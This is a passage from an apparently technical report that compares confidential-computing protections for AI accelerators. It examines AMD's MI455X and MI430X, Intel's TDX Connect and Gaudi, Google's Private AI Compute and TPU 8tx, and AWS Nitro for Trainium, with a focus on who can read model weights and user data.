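TDISP is a PCIe protocol, and AMD's developer page defines Trusted I/O as a way to extend a guest's TEE to PCIe devices. In Helios, however, the GPU connects to its processor over Infinity Fabric. This link is cache-coherent, so the processor can read GPU memory directly and keep copies in its own caches, and the hardware keeps those copies up to date.

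The most likely explanation is that Infinity Fabric carries PCIe's protocols as well as its own. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* describes the link as effectively a dedicated PCIe 6 connection with cache coherency added. It has 16 lanes at 64 gigabits per second, the same as a full-width PCIe 6 slot. Shan and colleagues report that the GPU's input and output chips can run Infinity Fabric, PCIe 6 or either form of UALink over the same lanes. CXL is a precedent, as another coherent link to which TDISP applies.

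If this explanation is correct, the AMD Secure Processor can treat the MI455X much like any other TDISP device. A separate PCIe connection that carries only the control messages seems less likely, because AMD doesn't mention one between the processor and the GPUs in its description of the Helios tray.

The link's encryption is more uncertain. "Universal link encryption" ought to include it, but AMD does not name a cipher for this link or explain who holds the keys. AMD might use IDE, the standard encryption for PCIe, or its own design. The choice matters to customers because outside experts have examined IDE's public specification, which is how Intel's employees found the three flaws disclosed in December 2025. A private design might avoid those flaws, but outsiders could not easily check it for others. AMD's public specification for SEV-TIO does not show which one AMD chose, since its latest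 listed revision dates from July 2025, a year before the MI455X's launch.

Cache coherency creates another path that AMD has to protect, because the hypervisor runs on the same processor cores that can now read GPU memory directly. Without an additional check, the hypervisor could read the weights there instead of intercepting them on the link. AMD could extend the reverse map table, which already covers the registers of trusted devices, to cover GPU memory. The GPU could also reject requests that do not come from the guest. The July paper presents coherent access as a performance feature and does not discuss how the hardware restricts it.

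### Which memory does AMD encrypt?

AMD advertises "encrypted memory and interconnects" on its Helios web page. In a Helios rack, the CPUs use DDR5 modules that plug into sockets on the circuit board, while each GPU has 12 stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside its package. A model's weights spend most of their time in HBM, so a buyer might assume that AMD encrypts it.

The available evidence suggests that only the processors' memory is encrypted. The Hot Chips slide used the phrase "SEV-SNP external memory encryption". SEV-SNP is a processor technology, and "external" describes DDR5 modules better than memory inside the GPU's package. In the April paper, AMD says that SEV encrypts DRAM and can work with memory attached over CXL, but does not mention HBM. The July architecture paper describes the HBM's capacity, speed and width in detail but does not mention encryption.

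Shan and colleagues report that AMD once planned to give each MI455X up to 1 TB of additional memory chips outside the GPU package, but has since dropped them. Those chips could also have counted as "external" memory. Without them, the Helios racks customers are receiving probably have no GPU memory outside the package for AMD to encrypt.

AMD may encrypt HBM but has not clearly said so. Until it does, it is safer to assume that the weights are readable inside the GPU's package and that only access controls keep the host from reading them, as on NVIDIA's H100.

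### Hardware has shipped, but verification tools lag behind

In July AMD said Helios was in full production and would start shipping by the end of the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production, will ship* (2026). A day after that report, Shan and colleagues described a slow start to production, with reliability problems in the connections between the trays.

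AMD nevertheless began volume shipments of the MI455X in the third quarter. Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online by early November and were running their latest models on them. AMD expected deployments to grow substantially in the fourth quarter, when Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and others were due to begin shipping systems.

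These deliveries do not mean that customers are using the confidential features. AMD calls Helios a reference design, and other companies build and sell the racks. Server makers or cloud providers have to enable the security features on AMD's CPUs, and the same is probably true of its GPUs. Helios racks from different suppliers could therefore offer different protection.

The software is harder to assess because AMD's overview of the Helios software does not mention a confidential mode or attestation. The overview describes ROCm (AMD's software for running programs on its GPUs, including the drivers), Fabric Manager and the tools for managing racks and clusters. Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Linux kernel patches suggest enablement of next-gen Instinct MI400-series AI GPU* reported that AMD has been adding support for a new generation of GPUs to the Linux kernel. That work covers the basic parts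 of the chip. A guest would also need the Linux code for inspecting and accepting a trusted device, most of which appears to be outside the mainline kernel.

In July, even ordinary software for the MI455X was behind schedule. Shan and colleagues wrote that AMD had missed its target for nightly automated tests of vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for serving language models, and had moved the date to October. The MI455X has a different instruction set from the MI355X, so AMD has to test much of its software separately on each. Confidential mode would add another configuration to test.

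A customer who wants to verify an MI455X needs AMD's root certificate for the GPU, a list of correct firmware measurements, and a program that checks the GPU's report against them. NVIDIA provides all of these for its GPUs. In August 2026, AMD's developer page offered certificates and firmware for EPYC processors up to the 9005 series, along with a guide to checking attestation reports from SEV-SNP guests. It listed no attestation tool for Instinct GPUs and no certificates for the EPYC 9006 processors that Helios uses. AMD may have given these to its largest customers privately, or published them since.

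Without such tools, the model company's key broker cannot check the GPU, so the company has to rely on the operator's assurance that the confidential mode is on.

Public cloud services are likely to take longer. AMD told investors that cloud providers would begin to offer virtual machines on EPYC 9006 processors in early 2027, according to Kovar. It did not mention any service that rents out an MI455X with its confidential features enabled. A provider might already use those features internally or for a selected customer, but an ordinary customer probably could not rent a confidential MI455X in early December 2026 and verify it independently.

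### The MI430X

AMD launched a second GPU in the same series, the MI430X, for scientific computing and for governments that want to run AI on their own infrastructure. In its launch announcement, AMD (2026) claims secure boot, encrypted links between GPUs and "hardware-based protections" for the whole MI400 series. Its April statement about TDISP also refers to the whole series. A paper about the MI455X contains the more detailed claims, including the use of AES-256-GCM, and the only published account of how a guest's protection extends over several GPUs. The Hot Chips footnote was also about the MI455X, so it is unclear whether the MI430X has the same weakness.

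AMD expects customers to connect MI430X GPUs directly to one another in a mesh, as in its earlier eight-GPU servers. A mesh has no scale-up switches that could observe or misdirect traffic, but the GPUs still need a way to agree on keys and confirm one another's identity.

The announced systems include two supercomputers, Discovery at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States and Alice Recoque in Europe, according to Jon Peddie Research's *AMD gets closer to revealing the MI430X GPU*. At a national laboratory, many users work for the institution that runs the machine or already trust it with their data. The confidential features would matter more to outside users, such as a hospital that wants to train a model on patient records without letting the laboratory's administrators read them.

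## What has Intel delivered for Gaudi?

Intel's Xeon 6 processors have TDX Connect, the host-side support for TDISP that lets a confidential virtual machine admit a trusted device. Intel has not documented any feature that would qualify its Gaudi accelerators as trusted devices. In practice, a customer who wants a confidential accelerator in an Intel server has to use an NVIDIA GPU.

### How TDX Connect gives a device direct access

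Intel stated in slides from 2024 that guests under TDX 1.0 and 1.5 trust no device, so all data has to pass through a bounce buffer in shared memory. TDX Connect, which Intel first described publicly in early 2023, removes this restriction for devices that support TDISP.

In its architecture specification, Intel (2025) gives the role of TSM to the TDX module, the software that already protects guests from the hypervisor. The module runs on the processor's main cores in a mode the hypervisor cannot enter. AMD uses a separate security processor for this role. Intel also added circuits to the processor's PCIe hardware to encrypt the link and check requests from devices.

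Intel and AMD differ most in how they control DMA. When the model company's accelerator requests a page of weights from the guest's private memory, the request arrives over the encrypted link with its T bit set. Intel's IOMMU looks up the address in translation tables that only the TDX module can write. Requests without the T bit go through the hypervisor's tables and cannot reach private memory.

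For each guest, the trusted tables point to the same protected page tables that the processor's cores use. An address therefore always refers to the same memory for the accelerator and the guest, and the hypervisor cannot redirect one without the other. AMD instead leaves the translation to the hypervisor and checks afterwards who owns the page.

The TDX module also makes sure that the hypervisor has cleared old translations from the IOMMU's cache before letting it free a private page or unbind a device. Otherwise the accelerator might keep writing to a page that now belongs to someone else.

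In return, the hypervisor gives up some control over the hardware. It enables TDX Connect separately on each of the processor's I/O hubs, which are groups of PCIe ports, each group with its own IOMMU. Once TDX Connect is enabled on a hub, only the module can write to the registers that control the hub's link encryption and trusted translation. To retrain a PCIe link, the operator must first unbind the devices from their guests and disconnect them.

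### What the guest checks

A device that supports TDISP starts out as an ordinary shared device. When the guest asks to use it as a private device, the hypervisor has the module lock it and map its registers and DMA. These mappings stay "pending", and neither side can use them until the guest accepts them. Before accepting them, the guest compares the evidence it received from the hypervisor with hashes that the module recorded.

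Intel's TDX Connect has the device sign its measurements, while AMD's security processor collects them unsigned. The signature lets a remote verifier check the measurements without having taken part in the SPDM session. Intel says it also protects devices in which a small root of trust takes the measurements and a larger, more exposed component manages the session. An attacker who took over the larger component could forge unsigned measurements but not the root of trust's signature.

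By default, the hypervisor collects this evidence once, when it connects the device, and gives the same copy to every guest. A guest can get newer evidence by sending a nonce, a random number used only once, which the device includes in a fresh signed report. This would let the model company confirm that a firmware fix is in place before releasing its weights. The signature alone doesn't show which guest the accelerator serves, so the company's verifier still depends on the guest to make the comparison with the module's records.

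Intel also warns that a guest should not rely on the hypervisor's claim that it has unbound a device. The guest should confirm this with the module before reusing any memory. Otherwise, the device may still be able to read whatever the guest writes there next.

### Does it work with accelerators "from any vendor"?

In a white paper on confidential AI, Intel promises a secure channel to "PCIe-compliant accelerators from any vendor". The host side fits this description, because TDX Connect follows a public standard and does not require Intel devices. But the accelerator must also support TDISP, an optional PCIe extension, to use TDX Connect.

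Even TDISP protects only the connection and the rules for using the device. In *Announcing Intel TDX Connect Support on Intel Xeon 6* (2025), Anand Pashupathy, who runs Intel's security software division, describes confidential AI as combining a TEE on the processor with another on the accelerator, with TDX Connect between them. The only AI accelerator he names is NVIDIA's Blackwell platform, and he makes no promise about Gaudi.

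### What is available in late 2026

In the 2025 announcement, Pashupathy listed support on "many" Xeon 6 processors with Performance-cores, the faster of Intel's two core types, so buyers need to check the specific model. He expected the operating systems and devices to follow later that year at the earliest.

Intel's Linux patches were still under review in 2026, and the interface to the TDX module was still changing. Intel's documentation page lists a September 2026 draft of the commands that software uses to control TDX Connect, and describes it as a new interface for a "simplified" architecture, so developers who wrote software for the 2025 design may have to revise it. A separate interface, through which the guest requests a device from the hypervisor, was also a draft. A February version of Intel's *TDX Guest Hypervisor Communication Interface 2.0* (2026) states that it implies no product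 commitment.

Microsoft has made the clearest commitment among cloud providers. Its head of product for Azure confidential computing, Vikas Bhatia, said in Intel's announcement that Microsoft would bring TDX Connect to future Azure confidential virtual machines. SecurityWeek's *Intel TDX Connect Bridges the CPU-GPU Security Gap* noted that neither Microsoft nor NVIDIA had given a date. An Intel product page from April 2026 lists Alibaba, Google Cloud and Azure as providers of TDX, but not specifically of TDX Connect.

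The services that already combine TDX with accelerators use bounce buffers and NVIDIA GPUs. *Confidential AI with GPU Acceleration*, by Ferron-Jones of Intel and Middleton of NVIDIA, reports that Alibaba, ByteDance, Google and Oracle have such systems in production. Its reference design pairs fifth-generation Xeon processors, the generation before Xeon 6, with Hopper or Blackwell GPUs. Customers can use Intel Trust Authority, Intel's attestation service, to check both the processor and the GPU. According to the paper, Xeon 6 and NVIDIA's GPUs have the architecture to support TDX Connect once the software matures.

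### How much would direct access save?

In April 2026 Intel published a system-level analysis of the overhead that bounce buffers add to AI inference on an H100 under TDX, intended to help system designers predict and reduce it. An independent study, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), tested two language models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on one H100 and found that confidential mode noticeably increased latency and reduced throughput. The overhead varies by model, so operators have to measure each model's capacity separately.

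On Blackwell GPUs, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) measured throughput losses of 13–27% when serving language models under TDX. The losses came mainly from copying data between the guest and the GPU rather than from the GPU's calculations. Each secure copy is slow to set up, and copies have to wait for one another. Software changes cut the loss to single digits, and a new way of handling copies in worker threads recovered up to 92% of the lost performance. Like Asad and Grunseid's results, this suggests that much of the loss is avoidable without new hardware.

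TDX Connect would therefore help a well-tuned chatbot service relatively little, since each request moves only a small amount of text. It should help more when large amounts of data move back and forth. For example, a service may store the KV cache of an inactive conversation in main memory and restore it when the user returns. *The Serialized Bridge* found that confidential mode doubled the delay in restoring it.

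Direct access would not reduce the overhead of encrypting traffic between GPUs, so a training job that spends much of its time exchanging data over NVLink would gain little.

### What Intel documents for Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3

Gaudi 3 is a deep learning accelerator with 128 GB of high-bandwidth memory. In its technical paper on the chip, Intel (2025) describes the PCIe interface, memory system and network ports at length, but does not mention a TEE, IDE, TDISP or encryption in those chapters. The chip has a memory management unit, which could in principle help separate users, but Intel presents it as a convenience for programmers.

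The paper also compares Gaudi 3 with Gaudi 2, which has 96 GB of memory and an older PCIe 4 connection. Gaudi 2 is very unlikely to support TDISP, because Intel introduced the chip in 2022, the year PCI-SIG published the standard, and engineers settle a chip's design long before its launch.

Gaudi may have other protections, such as secure boot, but as with AMD's MI350X, these would not keep out a dishonest operator. Intel probably can't add full TDISP support to existing cards through an update, because IDE needs its own circuits.

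The usual Gaudi 3 servers may also lack host processors that support TDX Connect. Dell's PowerEdge XE9680, which Intel uses in its reference design for Gaudi clusters, has fifth-generation Xeon processors, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Intel Gaudi 3 AI processor*. Those processors support TDX, but Intel announced TDX Connect for the later Xeon 6 chips.

Cloud customers can rent Gaudi 3, but that alone doesn't provide confidential computing. IBM advertises Gaudi 3 and TDX virtual servers as separate offerings on IBM Cloud and does not say whether a customer can combine them. Google Cloud, by contrast, sells TDX virtual machines with an NVIDIA H100 attached, as Young and Lugani explain in *From clicks to clusters*.

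### What a TDX guest with Gaudi cards leaves exposed

Suppose the model company runs its 140 GB model on Gaudi 3 from inside a TDX guest. Intel's technical paper does not describe this combination, so the example assumes Gaudi's driver can work through a bounce buffer. The model is too large for one card, so the company splits it across two in the same server.

As with AMD's MI300X, the guest has no documented way to agree on an encryption key with the cards, so the hypervisor can copy the weights from the bounce buffer. The table lists where weights, prompts or intermediate results would be exposed, as far as Intel's documents show.

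| Where the data is | Gaudi 3 hardware | Who might read it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared memory | The guest's bounce buffer | The hypervisor |
| Link to the processor | 16 lanes of PCIe 5 | Someone with a probe on the link |
| Accelerator memory | 128 GB per card | Host software with access to the card |
| Debugging and management connections | JTAG, UART and I2C | Technicians, or an intruder in the management controller |
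| Links between cards in a server | 21 Ethernet ports per card | Someone with physical access to the circuit board |
| Links to other servers | 3 Ethernet ports per card | Whoever controls the network switches |

A confidential mode has to close debugging connections, among other things. Intel lists JTAG, a standard interface for testing chips, for low-level debugging on a Gaudi 3 module. UART, a simple serial connection, serves a similar purpose and also connects to the server's management controller. Both are normal features of data centre hardware. The access they give may be limited, but the model company would need evidence that they cannot reach its weights, and Intel's paper describes no setting that would provide that evidence.

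Attestation of the TDX guest would not reveal these gaps, because it does not cover the accelerator.

### Why PCIe protection would not be enough

Gaudi chips exchange intermediate results over Ethernet, not PCIe. Each Gaudi 3 has 24 built-in Ethernet ports that run at 200 gigabits per second. In an eight-card server, each card uses three ports to connect to each of the other seven cards, and its remaining three ports lead out of the server. Intel's cluster reference design connects those outgoing ports to Ethernet switches to link 32 servers, or 256 accelerators.

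The chips use RDMA over Converged Ethernet, which lets one accelerator read or write another's memory without involving the CPU. This is fast, but the guest never handles the traffic and so cannot encrypt it. Even if Intel added TDISP and IDE to Gaudi's PCIe connection, data leaving through the Ethernet ports would still be unprotected. Those ports would need their own encryption, with keys that the operator could not obtain.

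The risk depends on whether the cards are in the same server. Within a server, the Ethernet connections are wires on a circuit board, so reading the traffic requires physical access and suitable equipment. The model company's two cards would be exposed in this way. A larger model spread over several servers would also send data through switches that the operator controls, and many data centre switches can copy traffic to another port for troubleshooting. An attacker who can forge packets might also be able to alter data in an accelerator's memory.

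Intel markets Ethernet as an open alternative to proprietary links such as NVLink. Because Ethernet is open, switches and cables are easier to buy from different suppliers, but tools that capture the traffic are also easier to find. NVIDIA could argue that unencrypted NVLink traffic is harder to capture because few people have an analyser for it.

In the PCIe card version of Gaudi 3, an extra board can link four cards directly, but traffic to other servers has to go through the host's network card. The guest could encrypt that traffic before it leaves the server, but the accelerator would first have to pass it to the guest through shared memory, where the hypervisor could read it.

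### Falcon Shores and its successors

Gaudi 3 was still on sale in July 2026. Intel had planned to follow it with a GPU called Falcon Shores, but told investors in January 2025 that Falcon Shores would be only an internal test chip. It shifted its attention to Jaguar Shores, a design for whole racks. In October 2025 it also announced Crescent Island, a GPU for inference, and planned to give customers samples in the second half of 2026.

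TDX Connect support in Xeon 6 does not guarantee that either chip will be confidential. Each would need TDISP, IDE and its own protected mode, along with certificates and reference measurements for verifiers. For Jaguar Shores, Intel would also have to protect the links between accelerators in a rack.

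## How does Google protect data on TPUs?

Google runs some Pixel phone features on TPUs in a system called Private AI Compute, which it designed to hide users' data even from its own administrators. Cloud customers cannot yet rent a TPU with similar protection. Google announced one, the TPU 8tx, in November 2026, but its product page lists it as "coming soon". The confidential accelerators Google currently rents out are NVIDIA GPUs.

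### What Private AI Compute is for

Sensitive data such as recordings and private messages is safest if it never leaves the phone. But Google's most capable Gemini models need more computing power than a phone has, so Private AI Compute sends the data to Gemini models on TPUs in Google's data centres. In the launch announcement, *Private AI Compute*, Yagnik (2025) promised that nobody but the user could access the data, "not even Google". Google first used the system for Magic Cue, which offers suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and for summarising transcripts in more languages in the Recorder app.

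Google owns the model, the chips and the building, unlike the model company in the earlier examples. So only the user's data needs protection, mainly from Google's own staff and anyone who steals their credentials.

### From the phone to the TPU

When a user asks Recorder to summarise a conversation, the phone must first show that it may use the service, without revealing whose request will follow. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, describes the process. The phone uses a certificate from its manufacturer to prove to a Google server that it is a genuine device. It also creates a token, disguises it mathematically and asks the server to sign it. The signature remains valid after the phone removes the disguise. The server can limit how many tokens each phone gets, but it cannot recognise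 a token when the phone uses it later.

The phone then connects through a relay that Cloudflare or Fastly operates. The relay receives the phone's internet address but cannot read the request. It hides the address from Google's servers, which can read the request. The phone repeats the token procedure for every new prompt, so Google cannot easily tell whether two requests came from the same person.

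Inside Google, a front-end server receives the request and passes it to an orchestration server, which chooses a TPU machine to run the model. The TPU machine returns the summary to the orchestration server, which sends it to another group of servers that check it against Google's policies and look for copyrighted text. All of these servers except the TPU machine run in SEV-SNP guests.

| Hop | Encryption | Check |
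|---|---|---|
| Phone to relay | A tunnel, with the request already encrypted for the front end | The relay checks the signed token |
| Phone to front end, through the relay | Noise, a public framework for encrypted protocols | The front end proves that it can use a key the phone already knows, and checks that the phone and app are genuine |
| Front end to orchestration server | ALTS, Google's internal counterpart to TLS | Each server checks a credential that the other received after attestation |
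| Orchestration server to TPU machine or answer filter | ALTS | The same |

The phone and the front end create temporary keys for each session, so someone who records the traffic cannot decrypt it later by stealing a long-term key. According to Google's technical brief *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the servers discard the user's data when the session ends.

Anderson and colleagues point out that neither protocol adds padding, so an observer can work out the length of a prompt and its answer despite the encryption. Timing can also reveal, for example, that a call has just ended and the phone has requested a summary. The reviewers considered these leaks small but advised padding for especially sensitive uses.

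### Who verifies whom

In Private AI Compute, Google's internal services do the verification, whereas a customer using a confidential NVIDIA GPU can choose a verifier to check evidence that the chip has signed.

The most important of these services is Borg Prime, which assigns work to machines across Google's network. When a server starts, it creates a pair of keys and sends Borg Prime an attestation report. If the report shows approved software on genuine hardware, Borg Prime signs a temporary token that certifies the server's public key. Two servers can then authenticate each other by checking each other's tokens. They don't need to examine the attestation reports because both trust Borg Prime to have done so.

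The phone's software contains the front end's public key, while the private key is in Keystore, a Google service that stores keys and uses them on behalf of other servers. When a request arrives, the front end sends Keystore its token from Borg Prime, and Keystore performs the decryption step only if the token is valid. In the reviewers' account, the phone relies on Google to use the private key only for approved servers, and doesn't check the processor's attestation report itself.

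Google's brief describes one detail differently: approved servers receive a secret key, and phones communicate only with servers that can prove they control it. Google still decides which servers to approve.

Google also publishes a ledger of cryptographic hashes, one for each program that Private AI Compute servers run. Google adds each hash before the program handles any traffic, creating a record it cannot easily change later. But a hash does not show what a program does, and the ledger alone cannot prove that a particular server is running a listed program. Anderson and colleagues found that only Google and auditors it had given internal access could check this.

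The auditing procedure was also unfinished. Google's instructions did not explain how to check that the signing keys were the right ones, so a program signed with an attacker's key could have passed. The reviewers were unsure whether the ledger covered every configuration file that might affect security.

### The hardened TPU platform

Google calls the last machine in the chain a "hardened TPU platform" and its security hardware the Titanium Intelligence Enclave. Titanium is Google's security architecture for servers. Google extended it to TPUs with Trillium, the sixth generation, for Private AI Compute.

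The root of trust is Titan, a security chip that Google designs. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) explains that Titan sits between a server's firmware storage and the components that boot from it. Titan rejects firmware that Google has not authorised or has since revoked. In Private AI Compute, attestation covers everything from the first piece of changeable code to the operating system, and uses keys that Google bound to the Titan chip at the factory.

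Google also uses Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that sits inside chips such as processors, GPUs and TPUs. It measures the chip's firmware and reports whether any debugging interfaces are on. Google admits a machine to production only if these reports match what it expects. Intel documents no comparable check for Gaudi's debugging interfaces.

The machine runs only software that Google has signed and authorised. It has no shell, which administrators normally use to log in and type commands, and Google makes no exception for emergencies. Anderson and colleagues found that looser permissions for repairs apply while the service is loading. Google told them that using these permissions requires a fresh installation and gives no access to data from a running service. The reviewers considered the rules appropriate but did not test how Google enforces them.

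Google's brief lists two further protections: memory encryption and an IOMMU that keeps malicious devices out of main memory. In 2024 Google Cloud was also adding IDE to its PCIe links.

The brief does not specify whether memory encryption covers the TPU's high-bandwidth memory, whether IDE protects the link between the TPU and its host, or how Google protects the links between TPUs. On network links, the 2024 document mentions only that some machine-learning equipment uses "proprietary transport security mechanisms".

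### Why "comparable to" a TEE?

Google claims that the platform's privacy and security are "comparable to a typical TEE" but does not explain the comparison. One clue is its diagram of the chain of trust, in which SEV-SNP protects the front end and the orchestration servers, and Titan protects the TPU platform.

SEV-SNP protects data even if the hypervisor is hostile, whereas Titan establishes only that a machine started with approved software. If that software gives administrators no access, they cannot read the user's data, much as if the machine had a TEE. But the user must then also trust the software that controls the TPU machine, and an attacker who found a flaw in it might be able to read prompts.

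This reading may be too pessimistic, because another passage in the brief suggests that TPU workloads also use AMD's TEE. Even so, a prompt's safety on the TPU itself would depend on Google's design.

### What NCC Group examined

Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days on the project, starting in spring 2025. They spent 21 days on the overall system architecture and 64 on selected components, including the front end, the relay, the ledger and the encrypted connections. Writing the public report took the remaining 15.

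The architecture review included the hardened TPU platform, but none of the detailed reviews examined the TPU's hardware or firmware. The scope also excluded the SEV-SNP platform, the phone apps and the code that implements ALTS. The review is therefore good evidence about how Google connected the parts, but much weaker evidence about the hardware they rely on, SEV-SNP and the TPU platform.

The consultants reported 11 findings and rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium-risk flaws would let an attacker exhaust the memory of a program that uses Google's session software, which could interrupt the service but would not expose data.

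The third medium finding concerned privacy. Google can see when a phone asks for a token and when an anonymous request arrives, so it can match the two if only one person is using the service at the time. Someone who regularly uploads unusually large documents might also stand out. The reviewers called timing attacks the most prominent privacy risk because a single insider could attempt one and Google would be unlikely to notice. They still considered such attacks hard to carry out while many people are using the service.

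Crash reports were another possible source of leaks. The consultants could not inspect Google's internal tools, so they watched by screen share as three programs crashed. None produced a copy of its memory, but developers could see the programs' error messages. Google said it removes everything except fixed text from messages written while a program is handling user data. It also said that only those three programs process raw user data, a claim the consultants had no practical way to confirm.

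They also looked briefly at more than 370 connections from these programs to other Google services and found few obvious privacy problems. Google's rules for these connections reduce accidental leaks, but a malicious program could ignore the rules.

### What Google as a whole could still do

Anderson and colleagues concluded that the system gives users strong protection against malicious insiders. A rogue administrator should not be able to read user data, even with control of the hypervisor on any number of servers. To extract data, an attacker would need to compromise Borg Prime, Keystore or the TPU hardware, and Google's procedures for each are meant to stop any one insider from doing that. But Google could still expose the data if it decided to "as a whole organization".

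According to the report, Borg Prime could issue a false token to a modified front end that copies each request to another system. Keystore would accept the token, and the phone would detect nothing. The relay would still hide who sent each request, unless the request's text identified the user or the relay company cooperated with Google. The reviewers thought a court order was the most likely reason for such cooperation.

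Yagnik's phrase "not even Google" is therefore accurate about employees acting without the company's approval, but not about the company itself.

According to the reviewers, Google cannot avoid having this power, because the TPU has to work on readable data and whoever designs a chip can build in a hidden way to extract it. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would solve the problem in theory, as would splitting the calculation among several companies so that none sees the whole input. But AI inference needs millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle today.

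The argument is convincing for the TPU but less so for Borg Prime. Google would have to add a hidden channel to a chip before manufacturing it, whereas it could issue a false token at any time. If phones checked AMD's signed attestation report for the front end against a public list of approved programs, it would be harder for Google to swap in a modified front end that secretly copies requests. Users would still have to trust Google's TPUs.

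### Which outside checks have arrived?

Google said in a reply included in the published report that it was fixing the two memory problems. On timing, it argued that the large number of users adds enough noise to make matching difficult, though the reviewers understood that it was also developing a mitigation.

Two forms of transparency were available at launch. Google had published the ledger of program hashes, and Pixel owners could see in their phone's network log when it had used Private AI Compute. For later releases, Google promised three more:

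- Outside experts would be able to inspect the attestation evidence from phones and servers, and confirm that it included only programs Google had approved for this purpose.
- Google would commission further audits and make more of its code and programs available for inspection.
- Its bug bounty programme, which pays researchers who report security flaws, would specifically cover Private AI Compute.

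The first would make the biggest difference, because it would help outsiders detect a false approval. As of early December 2026, Google does not appear to have announced that it has delivered any of the three. The main independent evidence is still a review of the system as it was in 2025, and Google updates the software frequently.

### What cloud customers can rent

Private AI Compute serves Google's own features, so the model company cannot use it to run its own model. The company would need a confidential virtual machine, which Google Cloud calls a Confidential VM, with an accelerator attached. The table compares Google's confidential GPU machines with its TPUs.

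| Accelerator | Host protection | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (A3 High machines) | Intel TDX | Available |
| NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 (G4 machines) | AMD SEV | Available |
| Trillium and Ironwood TPUs | None advertised | Available without a confidential mode |
| TPU 8t, 8i and 8i Max | None advertised | Coming soon |
| TPU 8tx | AMD SEV | Coming soon |

Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* mentions confidential use only for the 8tx. Google states in its documentation that customers cannot currently attach TPUs to Confidential VMs, as TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported in November. The restriction covers Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU and the newest one generally available to rent.

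The confidential GPU machines also have limits. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, customers can get the H100 version only as spot capacity, which Google may take back, or through flex-start, which makes them wait until a machine is free. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* says confidential GPU machines can't be joined into a cluster, so a model has to fit on one machine.

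According to Google Cloud's *Release notes*, the G4 version became generally available on 7 August 2026 with a single GPU. That GPU has 96 GB of memory, so the 140 GB model in the running example won't fit unless the company compresses the weights. Google lists the machine's protection only as "AMD SEV", which could mean SEV-SNP or the weaker original SEV, so a buyer should ask which one applies.

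Customers of these machines can verify more for themselves than Private AI Compute users can. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes open-source software that checks a server's attestation before an app sends it an encrypted prompt. It also describes Confidential Space, a service that lets several organisations combine data without showing it to one another or to Google. Confidential Space supports H100 GPUs, and customers can have Intel's attestation service check the environment instead of relying on Google. Apple's service on Google Cloud runs on NVIDIA GPUs and Intel processors with TDX, not on TPUs.

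### TPU 8tx

Vahdat (2026) announced the confidential TPU on 9 November in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. Google intends it for governments and regulated companies that want to use AI with sensitive data. It has the same silicon as the TPU 8t, a training chip. However, Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that Google replaced its own Arm-based Axion host processor with a fifth-generation AMD EPYC.

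AMD calls the 8tx the first cloud TPU system with "hardware-enforced confidential computing" (Gibson, 2026, *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI*). According to TechRadar's summary of AMD's description, the processor checks each TPU's identity and security configuration, then gives it direct access to protected memory. That closely resembles SEV-TIO, which these processors support, so the 8tx probably uses TDISP or something similar. If it does, the ordinary 8t chip must already contain the necessary circuits but lack a suitable host.

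Google has not explained why it did not use Axion. TechRadar suggests that Google wanted a processor with a longer security record, since all of Google's existing Confidential VMs use AMD or Intel processors. AMD says that Google's security experts have studied the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth.

AMD promises encryption for prompts, weights and intermediate data in the host's memory and in transit, and "hardware isolation" while the TPU is working. This wording suggests that access controls protect the TPU's own memory, as they do the H100's. It is unclear whether "in transit" includes the links between TPUs, which matter only for models too large for one TPU. The 8t has 216 GB of memory per chip, so the 140 GB model would fit on one 8tx if that chip has the same amount.

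Google also claims almost no loss of performance. In November, TechRadar noted that important security details were still unpublished. As with AMD's MI455X, a customer would need a way to verify the chip, and would need to know whether anyone other than Google can verify it.

Independent verification matters more because Google plans to let selected customers install the 8tx in their own data centres. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, argues that the technology reduces the risk from people with physical access, even in buildings that other companies run. The model company could place its weights on a TPU in a data centre that neither it nor Google controls. If Google alone could verify the TPU, the company would be protected from the data centre's operator but would still have to trust Google's verification.

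Google has not published a price or a shipping date. TechRadar, citing ServeTheHome, links the choice of processor to a 2027 qualification schedule, so customers may have to wait until then.

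## What does AWS's Nitro System guarantee for Trainium?

AWS promises that none of its employees can read the data a customer processes on a Trainium chip. The promise depends on the Nitro System, the hardware and software that run AWS's servers and give administrators no way to log in or read a customer's memory. Trainium2 customers can also get signed evidence of what software their server is running. That evidence does not appear to cover the chip's firmware, and AWS has published very little about encryption on Trainium's links or in its memory.

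### Removing the operator's means of access

AWS writes its own hypervisor and asks customers to trust it. In return, it leaves out the functions an administrator would need to read customers' data. AMD and Intel instead design their processors to protect data from a hostile hypervisor.

AWS's blog post *Confidential computing* separates two goals. The more important is to protect customers from the cloud operator. The other is to let customers shield sensitive work from their own staff, or from partners they do not fully trust. AWS says every Nitro-based instance (a virtual machine or whole server that a customer rents) meets the first goal automatically.

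On a conventional cloud server, the main processor runs a large hypervisor along with software for networking, storage, monitoring and management. In a 2025 talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, two AWS speakers described how the company moved these functions one at a time from the main processor to Nitro Cards, which are small computers on PCIe cards. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the cards handle all traffic between the server and the outside world, including commands from AWS. They are physically separate from the main board, where customers' programs run.

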